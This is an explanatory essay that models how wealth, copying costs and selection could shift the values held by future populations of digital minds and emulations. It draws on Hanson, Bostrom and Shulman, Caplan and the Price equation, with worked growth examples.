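# Wealth, replication and the values of future digital populations

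## Why creating digital minds takes capital, and the argument that follows

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Some might be copies of human brains and others new designs, but either way someone has to pay for the hardware and electricity, and whoever pays has a say in what kind of mind is created. Over many rounds of creation, this could change which values most minds hold, or which values most of the world's wealth serves. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson argued that fast, cheap copying of minds could restart the Darwinian evolution of human values, which runs too slowly among biological humans to keep up with a changing world.

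Hanson considered one kind of digital mind, the emulation, which he called an "upload" and which is also commonly called an "em". To make one, engineers would first need a model of the brain's small parts, such as synapses or cells, that predicts how each part's state changes as its neighbours act on it. They would then take a particular person's brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run the whole model on a computer. If the model is good enough, the computer would respond to a given input as the original brain would have. Hanson compares this to porting software to a new platform, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. An emulation would therefore start with the original person's memories, skills and values. The makers of a mind designed from scratch would instead determine its values, on purpose or by accident.

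Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, think many digital minds would be able to feel. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they hold that silicon can support mental states just as carbon can, and that faithful enough emulations would be conscious. The argument about values requires only that digital minds act on goals and pass those goals on to the minds they create, whether or not they are conscious.

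### Cheap copies, costly hardware

Copying a digital mind means copying data. A human pregnancy takes nine months and produces "a drooling baby" (Shulman and Bostrom 2020, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*), whereas a copied mind is an adult with all its training from the first moment.

Every running copy needs hardware, which draws power and gives off heat. Hanson assumed that a brain model takes about 10^15 instructions per second and as many bits of memory. From this he imagined an emulation with a body 7 millimetres tall that thinks some 260 times faster than a human on about 16 watts. His numbers rest on paper designs for nanomechanical computers, so they show only how a mind could be very cheap to run without being free. Shulman and Bostrom, citing Hanson's later work, say that doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond human, so a fixed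 budget can buy many slow minds or a few fast ones.

Factories can make more hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom expect them to do so as long as the minds' output covers the manufacturing cost. Population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. But if producers keep adding minds until one more earns only what it costs to run, wages fall towards machine subsistence, the cost of a mind's upkeep as natural resources run short. A copy that lives on wages alone then has nothing left to pay for further copies, and the surplus goes to the owners of scarce resources.

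A new mind's sponsor is the person, firm, state or other digital mind that pays for it. A sponsor doesn't have to be rich already. Hanson considers an emulation who works as a contract lawyer, at a time when contract lawyers still earn more than she needs to find life worth living. A lender could advance the price of a new brain and body, and her copy could repay the loan out of its earnings. The copy would start life in debt and without an endowment, meaning resources that a sponsor must set aside for a new mind before creating it. Such loans let poor minds multiply, but lenders hold the capital and choose which minds to fund. Hanson expects them to look for capable candidates with extreme and pliable values, who would be most likely to repay.

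Law could close the credit route, or at least narrow it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Some people would do it without the means to support the children, and the welfare system would soon be bankrupt. Societies would presumably respond with restrictions, such as a bond that covers the child's needs or a quota of permits, and Shulman and Bostrom think similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds. The fiscal problem is similar because a basic income shared equally among all minds would fall below what a human can live on as the number of minds grew. Shulman and Bostrom also want regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be adequately good, because parental sympathy protects most human children but nothing guarantees it in a firm that produces minds for profit.

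Neither paper goes on to say that a rule of this sort would make wealth a condition of creating minds, but a bond plainly would. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose a mind costs $1,000 a year to run, savings earn 5 percent, and the law demands an endowment large enough to cover the running cost forever. The endowment is then $1,000 / 0.05 = $20,000. Someone with a million dollars can create fifty minds. Someone with $10,000 can create none, however productive the fifty-first might have been, unless a lender puts up the bond. (Equal quotas would not have this effect, unless people could sell them.)

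### The selection argument

A lineage consists of a sponsor, the minds it pays to create, and all the minds that descend from them. The following argument concludes that some lineages will change the values of the whole population.

1. Creating a mind and keeping it running takes resources.
2. Holders of resources differ in how much they create and in what they value, and these differences go together.
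3. New minds resemble what their sponsors wanted.
4. The process repeats, as new minds earn money that pays for further minds.
5. So the mix of values shifts towards the values of the fastest-growing lineages.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but lawmakers can change who may turn resources into digital minds and at what price. It is disputed whether such rules could stop the process or redirect it.

Premise 2 is disputed on two points. The first is whether caring about anything besides growth slows growth. If a lineage that loves music can expand as fast as one that loves only expansion, then values and growth are uncorrelated and the argument favours neither lineage. The second is whether owners use their wealth to create descendants or spend it on things that create no minds, such as yachts.

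Premise 3 depends on value fidelity, the degree to which new minds hold and keep the values their sponsor meant them to have. Humans pass on their values unreliably. In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) describes children as "very lossy copies" of their parents. He sees the same problem in institutions, because a foundation can only grow by hiring, and each new hire pulls its values back towards those of the general pool of employees. He suggests that direct control over the next generation's values may be the most fundamental change that machine intelligence would bring. Hanson also expects copying to transmit values far more reliably than upbringing does. Whether designers will have such control is an open question, and the premise also requires the values to persist after the minds are created.

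Premise 4 raises the question of how long the compounding can continue. A few centuries contain only about a dozen human generations, too few for selection to have much effect. Minds that copy themselves in minutes could go through far more generations in the same time, if resources keep growing fast enough to support them.

The words "go together" in premise 2 distinguish selection from luck. Suppose two sponsors start out equal and a fire destroys one sponsor's data centre. The other sponsor's values now guide most minds, but those values didn't cause this, and if history ran again the fire might strike the other building. Biologists call this kind of change random drift. Under selection, the values themselves affect growth, so the same side tends to win in most reruns. Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models selection among groups with rival values. In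 the model, a group's share rises while it spreads faster than the population's average and falls while it spreads more slowly. Luck largely averages out among thousands of independent sponsors, but it might not among five. If a handful of firms owned most of the hardware at the start, accidents could determine much of the outcome before selection had time to work. "Value drift" is broader than random drift and covers any change in a population's values over time, including change caused by selection.

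### Owners and replicators

The premises don't specify whose wishes cause digital minds to multiply. Owners might create minds that share their values, or some minds might want to multiply and do so themselves.

In the owners' channel, a foundation that wants the rainforests to survive might pay for a thousand digital minds with the same goal, then use the money they earn to pay for a thousand more. None of these minds particularly wants copies of itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values favour. When a parent hires a security guard to watch the children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what the parent values. The foundation's minds supply labour as the guard does, but they also share their employer's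 values. Bostrom and Shulman note that copying a mind produces a population of identically motivated agents when its goal is non-indexical, meaning that the goal makes no reference to whoever holds it. The foundation's minds are therefore allies, but they would be competitors if each wanted to be rich itself.

Hanson's contract lawyer is an example of the replicators' channel. He first assumes that she is neutral about having more minds like herself around, and agrees to a copy whenever its life would be worth living. He then adds her liking for the company of copies and her dislike of the extra competition for work. Together these determine the lowest income at which she will make another copy. A lawyer who badly wants copies will accept a lower income, so she keeps copying after the others have stopped. Wages fall to near her minimum, many of the other lawyers lose their work, and a large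 fraction of all contract lawyers end up being copies of her, though no patron intended this. The extreme case is what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible.

Without the wish for copies, the lawyer's lineage would lose its advantage, but the foundation's minds would keep multiplying because the foundation would still have a reason to pay for them. Doubts about premise 3 also affect the two channels unequally. An exact copy of the lawyer has her values at the moment of copying without anyone having to design them, whereas a foundation that builds minds from scratch has to get their values right. The channels can operate together, as when an investor who cares only about returns lends money to the lawyer.

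The replicators' channel might lead to what Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an "evolutionary future", which competition between actors produces and almost no one would have chosen. In one of his scenarios, competition reshapes digital minds to be better workers, with more focus or more fear of underperforming. Their goals change in the process, and the world moves in a direction that nobody wanted beforehand. Through the owners' channel, some people get roughly the future they chose, but they may be few, and everyone else may like the result no better than an evolutionary future.

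### Minds, wealth and values

Suppose that after some years only the foundation's lineage and the lawyer's lineage exist. The foundation's has 100 minds and 800 units of wealth, and the lawyer's has 900 minds and 200 units. The lawyer's lineage then has a headcount share (its fraction of all minds) of 90 percent and a wealth share (its fraction of all wealth) of 20 percent.

Value share is the fraction of minds, or of resources, guided by a given set of values, regardless of lineage. It can differ from the other two shares because minds can change their values. Suppose 300 of the lawyer's copies, which hold 50 units in total, have adopted the goal of protecting the rainforests, while 20 of the foundation's minds, which control 300 units, have abandoned it.

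| | Foundation's lineage | Lawyer's lineage | Rainforest values, in either lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds (of 1,000) | 100 (10%) | 900 (90%) | 380 (38%) |
| Wealth (of 1,000 units) | 800 (80%) | 200 (20%) | 550 (55%) |

Crawford treats a group's influence as its number of members times their average influence. If influence equals wealth, the average mind in the foundation's lineage has 36 times as much influence as the average copy of the lawyer, which more than makes up for the lineage being outnumbered nine to one.

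Gaps like these may not last. Hanson expects emulations who copy themselves wildly, just because they like having many copies, to gain numbers at first but later fall behind in both numbers and wealth. He reasons that selection favours the lineages with the best long-term return on what they spend. He thinks those who prefer few copies should expect to leave a "rich but marginalized lineage", whose members could be comfortable or even very rich individually while their share of total wealth and population shrinks.

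A lineage or a set of values can therefore "dominate" by having a majority of minds, of resources or of political power. Minds matter most to someone concerned with how many lives go well, and resources to someone who wants to know what becomes of distant galaxies. Political power could follow either, depending on the constitution. If each mind had one vote, the lawyer's copies would control the law. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, that includes control of transfer payments and the system of property rights, so the copies could vote the foundation's wealth away. But if every new mind gets a vote and money buys new minds, the foundation could spend its 800 units on creating a majority of its own.

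## How a difference in growth changes the mix of values

Take a population with only two lineages, A and B. The odds of A against B are A's size divided by B's, where size can mean headcount or wealth as long as it means the same thing for both. A lineage with 1 percent of all wealth has odds of 1 to 99. Suppose that A grows at a constant yearly rate gA and B at a constant rate gB, both compounding continuously. After t years A has multiplied by e^(gA × t) and B by e^(gB × t), so:

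odds after t years = starting odds × e^((gA − gB)t)

Growth and losses that both lineages share cancel out, so a tax that takes a tenth of everyone's wealth doesn't change the odds.

In a hypothetical case, A starts with 1 percent of all wealth, and its wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than B's. The ratio of A's wealth to B's must rise 99-fold before A owns half, which takes ln(99) / 0.01, or about 460 years. With a five-point advantage, it takes about 92 years.

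A's share stays small for most of that time, so someone who checked the wealth shares after a century could easily conclude that nothing was happening. With the one-point advantage, A needs 240 years to grow from 1 percent to 10 percent, and another 220 to reach half. If it had started at one in ten thousand, it would first have needed 460 years to reach 1 percent. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual-based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* makes the same point about advantageous genes, which spend most of their rise at low frequency.

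### Growth instead of years

Nobody knows how fast an economy of digital minds would grow, so it helps to work with total growth instead of time. Let G be the factor by which B grows over the whole period, and let ρ be the growth ratio, gA/gB. A then grows by a factor of G^ρ, so the odds of A against B are multiplied by G^ρ / G = G^(ρ − 1).

If A grows at 5.5 percent a year and B at 5 percent, the growth ratio ρ is 1.1. (B might earn the same return as A but spend an extra half percent of its wealth each year on things that don't grow.) By the time B has grown a millionfold, A's odds have risen by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, and its share has gone from 1 percent to about 4 percent. With a growth ratio of 1.5, the odds rise a thousandfold and A's share reaches 91 percent.

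| Growth ratio | A's share after B grows a millionfold, from 1% | Growth B must undergo before A reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1% | about 4 × 10^199 |
| 1.1 | 3.9% | about 9 × 10^19 |
| 1.2 | 14% | about 9.5 billion |
| 1.5 | 91% | 9,801 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 99 |

Halving A's advantage squares the growth, G, that it needs to reach a given share. Physical limits on G could therefore prevent a weak advantage from changing the mix much, even if a strong one still would. The result also depends on the starting share. At a growth ratio of 1.1, a lineage that starts with 30 percent has 63 percent after the same millionfold growth.

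If growth stops when the resources run out, multiplying both growth rates by the same factor only produces the same mix sooner. Suppose better hardware raises A's growth rate from 5.5 to 55 percent and B's from 5 to 50. The odds change ten times as fast per year, but B completes its millionfold growth in 28 years instead of 276, and A's share at that point is 4 percent in both cases. If the hardware instead adds 45 points to both rates, making them 50.5 and 50, the gap per year is unchanged but the ratio of the rates drops to 1.01. A's share is then barely larger than it was at the start when B completes its millionfold growth.

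Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, objects to reporting a ratio of growth rates as the strength of selection, because the ratio doesn't determine how fast a mutant spreads per hour or per day. If two populations have the same difference in growth rates, their mixes change at the same speed, even if one has a much larger ratio. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that the ratio and the difference can even rank mutants in opposite orders. For example, one rival might double four times while B doubles twice, and another might double nine times in the same period while B doubles six times. The first has the higher ratio (2 against 1.5), but the second gains three extra doublings on B instead of two. The difference is the right measure for predicting the mix by a certain date. The ratio is better when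 the amount of growth is limited, though it has no meaning when B isn't growing.

Microbiologists use the ratio to measure fitness. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks since 1988. In *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, Wiser and Lenski (2015) define fitness as the number of doublings one competitor achieves divided by the number the other achieves. In the population they studied, fitness relative to the ancestor rose from 1 to about 1.8 over 50,000 generations. If equal numbers of these evolved bacteria and their ancestors are mixed, and the mixture grows a hundredfold in a day, the ancestors multiply about 18-fold and the evolved bacteria about 182-fold. The evolved bacteria then end the day as 91 percent of the flask.

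The researchers dilute the population in each flask a hundredfold every day and the survivors grow back, so selection continues without any lasting expansion. G should therefore count growth that replaces losses as well as growth that adds to the total, so long as the losses fall on both lineages in proportion to their size. Digital minds might also have a high turnover. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase obsolete minds very often and replace them with more productive ones on the same hardware. Those losses would fall hardest on the less productive lineages, and selection could continue after the stock of hardware stopped growing.

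### Endowments and loans

The odds equation applies to both headcount and wealth, but a lineage's starting share of one can be very different from its starting share of the other. Suppose two sponsors each divide 100 units of wealth among new minds, and one gives each mind 1 unit while the other gives each 10. Each lineage has half the wealth, but the first has 100 minds and the second has 10, so their headcount shares are 91 and 9 percent.

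If the law requires at least 5 units per mind, the first sponsor can afford only 20 minds, and its share of the headcount falls to 67 percent. At a minimum of 10 units, the two sponsors have equal headcounts. Any higher minimum constrains both, so each sponsor's share of the headcount matches its share of the wealth. Sponsors lose nothing until the minimum exceeds what they would have given each mind without it.

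Even without such a law, the first sponsor's early lead may not be worth much. Suppose for now that capital earns 5 percent a year, a mind's upkeep is 0.05 units a year, and minds earn no wages. The hundred minds with small endowments spend all their income. The ten others need only a tenth of theirs, and if they save the rest, their lineage has 200 units after about fifteen years. It could then switch to endowments of 1 unit and have 200 minds, compared with the first sponsor's 100.

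Wages affect how the mix of values changes, and loans against future wages affect it more. Suppose each mind costs 10 units to set up. A rich lineage has 100 units, and each of its minds earns 0.4 units a year after running costs, a return of 4 percent. A poorer lineage has only 10 units, but each of its minds earns 0.8 units, a return of 8 percent. Both reinvest everything, and wages hold steady. Without credit, the poorer lineage starts with one mind and needs about 58 years to catch up with the rich lineage, which starts with ten.

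A lender then offers to advance 8 of the 10 units needed to start each mind, at 5 percent interest. The poorer lineage can now start five minds with its own 10 units. Each mind brings in 0.8 units a year and pays 0.4 in interest, which leaves 0.4 on the 2 units the lineage put up, so the lineage's own wealth grows at 20 percent a year. The rich lineage has no use for the loan because its minds earn less than the interest. The poorer lineage overtakes it in headcount after about four years and in wealth after about fourteen.

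Credit has made the rich lineage's head start matter less, and it has widened the gap in growth from 4 points to 16 by magnifying a difference in earnings. Selection now favours whatever values go with high wages or with looking like a safe borrower, so Hanson's prediction that lenders would prefer pliable minds matters for the outcome. The boom should fade as the copies drive down their own wages, because borrowing adds nothing to growth once a mind's net earnings fall to the interest on its set-up cost. By then the borrowers could be a large majority of minds, with lenders holding claims on much of what the borrowers earn.

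If sponsors may borrow the minimum endowment, the rule mostly screens for minds that lenders trust. If the endowment must be free of debt, the poorer lineage in the example again starts with one mind.

### When new minds differ from their sponsors

All of this tracks lineages, and a lineage can grow while the values it began with fade. In 1970 the American-born scientist George Price published an equation that separates the two processes. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it, the equation is:

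change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z can be anything measurable about a mind. If z is 1 for a mind that wants to protect the rainforests and 0 for any other, the average of z is the value share of rainforest protection. Relative success, w, is the share of the new population that descends from a given mind divided by that mind's share of the old one. Δz is the difference in z between a mind and its descendants. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when minds with higher z also have higher w, and E is the average over the old population. The first term is selection and the second is transmission.

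Let q be each type's share of the old population and z its value. Let q′ be the share of the new population that descends from that type, and z′ the average value among those descendants. The change in the population's average value is the sum of q′z′ minus the sum of qz. Adding and subtracting the sum of q′z turns this into the sum of (q′ − q)z plus the sum of q′(z′ − z). The first sum is the part of the change that comes from shifts in the types' shares, with values held at z. The rest comes from differences in value between each type and its descendants, with shares held at q′.

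Suppose 40 of 100 minds care about rainforests. In one round, each of them is replaced by three new minds and each of the other 60 by two, so both groups have 120 descendants. But a tenth of the first group's descendants don't care about rainforests. The selection term is the rise in the first group's share of the population from 40 to 50 percent, or +10 points. The transmission term is that 50 percent share times a loss of one tenth, or −5 points. The share of minds that care about rainforests therefore ends at 45 percent, which matches the direct count of 108 out of 240.

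The 50 percent and the 45 percent are both correct, but they measure different things. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that q′ is defined by ancestry, so it counts the descendants of rainforest minds whatever they now want. It is therefore a lineage's share of the population, while the average of z is a value's share. Frank also allows a descendant to have several ancestors, each with a fractional claim, which would cover a mind that two firms had paid for jointly. The shares needn't be headcounts. Gardner notes that some individuals can carry more weight than others, so the same equation works if each mind is weighted by its wealth.

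Errors in transmission don't always change the average. If as many new minds picked up rainforest values by accident as lost them, the second term would be zero. In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), Frank distinguishes unbiased change of this kind, which only adds variety, from biased change, which shifts the average in one direction. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) applies Price's equation to human traditions and argues that their well-designed features may owe more to biases in transmission than to selection. Similarly, if every maker of digital minds used similar training methods, and those methods biased new minds towards the same few values, that bias could change the mix of values more than differences in growth would.

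Frank quotes two critics of the equation, Nowak and Highfield, who call it the equivalent of a tautology and say it can fool people into thinking they have built a model. They're right that it predicts nothing by itself, and Gardner agrees. The covariance in one round doesn't determine the covariance in the next, so to follow a population over many rounds, one has to assume something about how growth and transmission behave.

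### Where selection and leakage balance

The simplest assumption is that both stay constant. In each generation, let a mind with the favoured values leave 1 + s descendants for every one that another mind leaves. A fraction m of those descendants lose the favoured values, and nobody ever regains them. If the favoured values have share p, their share in the next generation is:

p(1 + s)(1 − m) / (1 + sp)

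The share stops changing when this equals p, which happens at:

p = 1 − m(1 + s)/s

With an advantage of 5 percent and a leakage of 1 percent, the favoured values settle at 79 percent, whether they start rare or universal. Other values permanently hold the remaining 21 percent, because leakage adds to their share as fast as selection reduces it. Geneticists call this mutation–selection balance. In Frank's version, a harmful gene settles at a frequency of μ/s, the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage. This also gives 21 percent when the disadvantage is measured against the fitter type.

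With a leakage of 5 percent the formula gives a negative number, and the favoured values die out, even though their growth advantage is also 5 percent. Each favoured mind leaves 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 successors that share its values, slightly fewer than the one that any other mind leaves. The break-even leakage is s/(1 + s), or 4.8 percent. If a population starts with only the favoured values, their share falls below half by the twentieth generation, to 14 percent after a hundred generations and to about 2 percent after five hundred.

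If one generation is the time in which B doubles, the advantage s is related to the growth ratio ρ by 1 + s = 2^(ρ − 1). An advantage of 5 percent then corresponds to a growth ratio of about 1.07. At a ratio of 1.5, the advantage could offset leakage of up to 29 percent per doubling of B. How much leakage to expect is an empirical question, and the evidence about value fidelity bears on it.

Rivals can also fail to pass on their values intact. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) compares two genotypes by their replacement rates, meaning the number of offspring times the fraction free of mutations. The fitter genotype survives only while its replacement rate is higher. Values that are passed on more accurately can therefore win even if they spread more slowly. For example, values that spread 10 percent faster but are lost in 12 percent of each generation have a replacement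 rate of 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968, so they lose to slower values that are lost in only 1 percent, whose rate is 0.99. Exact copies of Hanson's contract lawyer would have this advantage over minds that the foundation builds from scratch. Values that are simple to specify or easy to check might also have it, whatever their other merits.

A small return flow makes a big difference near the threshold. In the case with 5 percent leakage, the favoured values die out, but if 1 percent of everyone else's descendants come to hold them in each generation, they settle at 34 percent. Bull and colleagues show that any return flow removes the strict threshold, although a very small one leaves the result almost the same. Many human values seem to have a return flow, since people often become religious or environmentalist without having parents who were. A value that minds can reach by reasoning would be harder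 to eliminate than an arbitrary one.

The length of a generation matters here, although it didn't for pure growth. Frank points out that if copying errors accumulate over several rounds for each round of selection, the effect of transmission grows relative to that of selection. Suppose digital minds think a hundred times faster than humans while their lineage's wealth doubles every ten years. They live through a thousand subjective years per doubling. If 1 percent of them change their values in each subjective century, nearly 10 percent have changed by the time wealth doubles. Speeding up thought without speeding up growth therefore increases the effect of leakage relative to selection.

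Leakage can also come from selection inside a lineage. Some of the rainforest foundation's minds may start copying themselves for its own sake and displace minds more committed to the foundation's purpose. Frank treats competition within groups as a bias in what the groups transmit. In his model of groups whose members can grab resources from one another, the tendency to grab settles at 1 − r, where r is the fraction of total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. A lineage of exact copies has almost no internal variation, so r is close to 1 and internal selection has little effect. Frank adds that if limited space or resources force all groups to produce about the same output, selection between groups nearly stops while selection within them continues. A law that gave every lineage an equal quota of minds could have that effect.

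### What the model leaves out

The equations assume that growth rates don't depend on how full the world is. Chevin describes a case in which two types have the same maximum population, and the faster-growing type's advantage shrinks to zero as the population approaches that maximum. If two lineages have secure property, their shares could likewise stay at whatever they were when the last unowned resources were claimed.

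This account also leaves out chance. Bull and colleagues note that in a finite population with no return flow, accidents will eventually eliminate the favoured type even when selection supports it. In their model this hardly matters as long as the population times the leakage rate is well above one. For ten thousand minds with 1 percent leakage, the product is 100, which is easily enough if their values change independently. But ten thousand copies that all receive the same faulty software update may change together, which would make the effective population closer to one than to ten thousand.

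The threshold also depends on simplifications. Real minds would hold many mixtures of values, not just two, and according to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, whether a threshold exists, and where it lies, depends on the fitness assumed for each variant. No one has measured this kind of fitness for the values of digital minds.

Perhaps the largest omission is interaction between lineages. Real lineages could trade with, steal from, fight, persuade, tax or outvote one another, and any of these could change the shares without a difference in growth. A value's advantage may also depend on how common the value is. If a lineage does well because it supplies a skill that few others have, its growth will slow as the skill becomes more common. If its advantage disappears when it reaches 30 percent of the population, its share will stop rising near 30 percent, even if G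 is a trillion.

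## Position one: minds built to replicate take over

The growth equations don't determine which lineages will grow fastest. In 1994 Hanson predicted that it would be the lineages of capable people who keep copying themselves even when the pay is very low. He expanded the idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where he is fairly cheerful about the result. Other writers start from similar premises and reach much gloomier conclusions.

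### Low wages and the few who accept them

Most workers in rich countries earn far more than it costs to keep them alive. Hanson thinks this is because substitutes for human workers are scarce. Raising and training an adult takes about two decades, and for a few centuries the economy has grown faster than the population. Copying emulated minds would remove that scarcity. He expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities once engineers have scanned 1,000 people whose copies compete for jobs and have found 1,000 useful tweaks to the emulations.

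Hanson admits that few people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence pay today. But as the contract lawyer's case showed, a few willing people can fill a whole profession, as long as they can't conspire to keep wages up. Their copies can also retrain for other professions. The contract lawyer's copies will become surveyors too if a surveyor's pay covers a copy's minimum income plus the cost of training, and someone will lend the money.

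Selection of this kind could be much faster than in the examples with growth ratios of 1.1 or 1.5. When wages drop below the minimum most people would accept for a copy, their lineages stop growing. A willing lineage that starts as one mind in a million then needs only twenty doublings to match everyone else combined. Hanson expects an emulation economy to double about once a month, so this could take less than two years. His fellow George Mason economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib, called monthly doubling its "single craziest claim". Caplan expects zoning, other regulation and shortages of natural resources to slow growth, and would be amazed if the growth rate even doubled. At 6 percent a year, roughly twice the present rate, twenty doublings take about 230 years. However, a lineage can grow faster than the economy by taking jobs from its rivals.

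Hanson thinks human values already conflict with maximum growth. In his view, our desires for comfort, leisure and friendship once helped our ancestors multiply, and falling birth rates show only that our surroundings have changed faster than we have. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century. Given enough generations, groups like this might dominate even without digital minds.

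In 1994 Hanson suggested that billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all jobs. This would happen if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, or if hardware were so cheap that the earliest emulations could run very fast and gain a long lead in experience. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls all the copies of one human a clan and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. The humans copied to make those clans would still be only about one in eight million of the people now living.

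Whether these clans count as rich depends on whether one measures each member's wealth or the clan's number of copies. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes argued about who should benefit from redistribution. Hanson pointed out that the most copied minds would be among the poorest individually, while their clans would be the richest in copies. Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor, however many copies either had.

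### What the winners would be like

Other traits would spread along with willingness to work for little. Hanson expects typical emulations to be about as exceptional, by present standards, as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. From research on productive workers, he predicts that they would tend to be clever, conscientious, agreeable, religious, married and early risers. They might work twelve hours a day by their own clocks. He thinks their poverty would push them back towards the values of farming societies, with more respect for honour and hierarchy and less for leisure, travel and variety.

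Their attitude to death would probably change as well. Suppose a new copy has a small chance of earning a fortune, but will most likely run out of money and lose its hardware. Someone who sees that ending as death may refuse to make the copy, while someone else may see it as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. If such gambles pay well enough on average, the second person's lineage will grow faster. In *The Age of Em*, the second attitude is part of ordinary working life. Copies called "spurs" do most of the work, starting with the workday and ending or retiring when it finishes. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, though what they learn on the job is lost.

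In *On Evolved Values*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson also predicts that minds will come to want descendants for their own sake, which the argument so far doesn't require. Human brains are unusually good at abstract thought, but our motives are still a jumble of habits and desires that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He expects further evolution to replace the jumble with an explicit wish for more descendants, because a mind that knows its aim can work out how to pursue it in unfamiliar surroundings. This claim is stronger than the one about wages, because a few rounds of copying could favour people who don't mind being copied, while an explicit wish to multiply might take much more evolution.

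Hanson thinks most emulations would find their lives worth living, so he doesn't regard the result as a catastrophe. They would be poor, with wages barely above their costs, but they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. They would spend their leisure in comfortable, beautiful virtual worlds, and he says that productive people tend to be happier. In the debate with Hughes, he adds that creating such lives is good in itself, so policies that raise wages by preventing most emulations from existing have a moral downside. He compares a mind that would rather have many poor copies than one rich copy to parents who give up leisure to have children.

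The weak point here is that selection favours minds that "value life even when life is hard", so they would probably approve of their lives whether or not we would. Someone who thinks a life is good if the person living it thinks so can accept their judgement, but anyone who thinks a good life needs leisure, variety or children of one's own will want to know why those things disappeared. Hanson reasonably asks such readers to look closely at their descendants' point of view before disowning them, but this doesn't show that readers who still disown them afterwards would be wrong.

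### Would employers copy the most docile?

Caplan accepts for the sake of argument that emulations are possible, but disputes who would be copied. Hanson mostly reasons by analogy that emulations will behave as humans do because they are copies of humans. But he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of people. Caplan asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", who serve without complaint. Such a population would resemble us much less than Hanson says. In a later Econlib post (2016), Caplan adds that docile slaves are more profitable than rebellious ones because their owners needn't spend resources on frightening them.

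In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that workers in the past differed greatly without being alien to us. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. He also denied that fear makes good workers. In his reading of the research, threats of pain help only with the most routine physical labour. He considered the few hundred most productive people alive the best guide to what emulations would be like.

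Caplan then checked a sample of the book's claims and judged it 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages Caplan had picked and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be robot-like. Hanson asked him to name any highly productive workers who fit that description.

This is a reasonable challenge for jobs that need initiative or persuasion, but less convincing for work that is routine even for an emulation. Present-day workers are also an imperfect guide because they can quit. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson makes a separate argument about consent. The first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned expect their emulations to be treated decently, or someone kills them against their will. But not every volunteer would need such assurances. In *Superintelligence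 18*, an online reading group's discussion of a later book by Bostrom, one participant suggests recruiting egoists who don't identify with their copies and so don't care what happens to them. Hanson's own reasoning about wages implies that a few volunteers can supply a whole industry.

Hanson's other reply is that owners would gain little from slaves when free emulations already work for close to the cost of their hardware. He also argues that slavery has been rare in history, although Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, says that parts of Hanson's historical review are wrong.

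Caplan expects humans to own everything, including the emulations, and expects selection for docility to keep it that way. If he is right, docile minds could make up nearly all of the population and own none of the wealth. They would multiply because their owners found them useful, but they would take over only in number, since their owners' values would still direct the world's resources.

### Changing the mind itself

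*The Age of Em* assumes that brains are too complex to reorganise, beyond a limited set of tweaks. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubts that employers would stop there. He expects them to use stimulants and suppress sexual desire until emulations think only about their task. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that many apparent distractions are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who neglect their colleagues often lose out to those who don't. He thinks repurposing human habits makes more sense than discarding them, at least early in the emulation era, but he offers no assurance about what comes later.

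In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers what could happen if engineers did learn to take minds apart. In the scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", they isolate parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of others. An emulation that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. Later it rents modules for language, and finally one that examines its goals and manages its assets. Modules that fit a common standard work with more partners and earn more. Minds that do everything themselves lose ground to more efficient competitors. Eventually the economy could be extremely productive but contain no human-like minds, and perhaps nothing conscious to benefit from it.

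The scenario depends on minds working efficiently when split into separate modules. Bostrom allows that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and that both might need a matching executive module. In that case the best unit might be about as complex as a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

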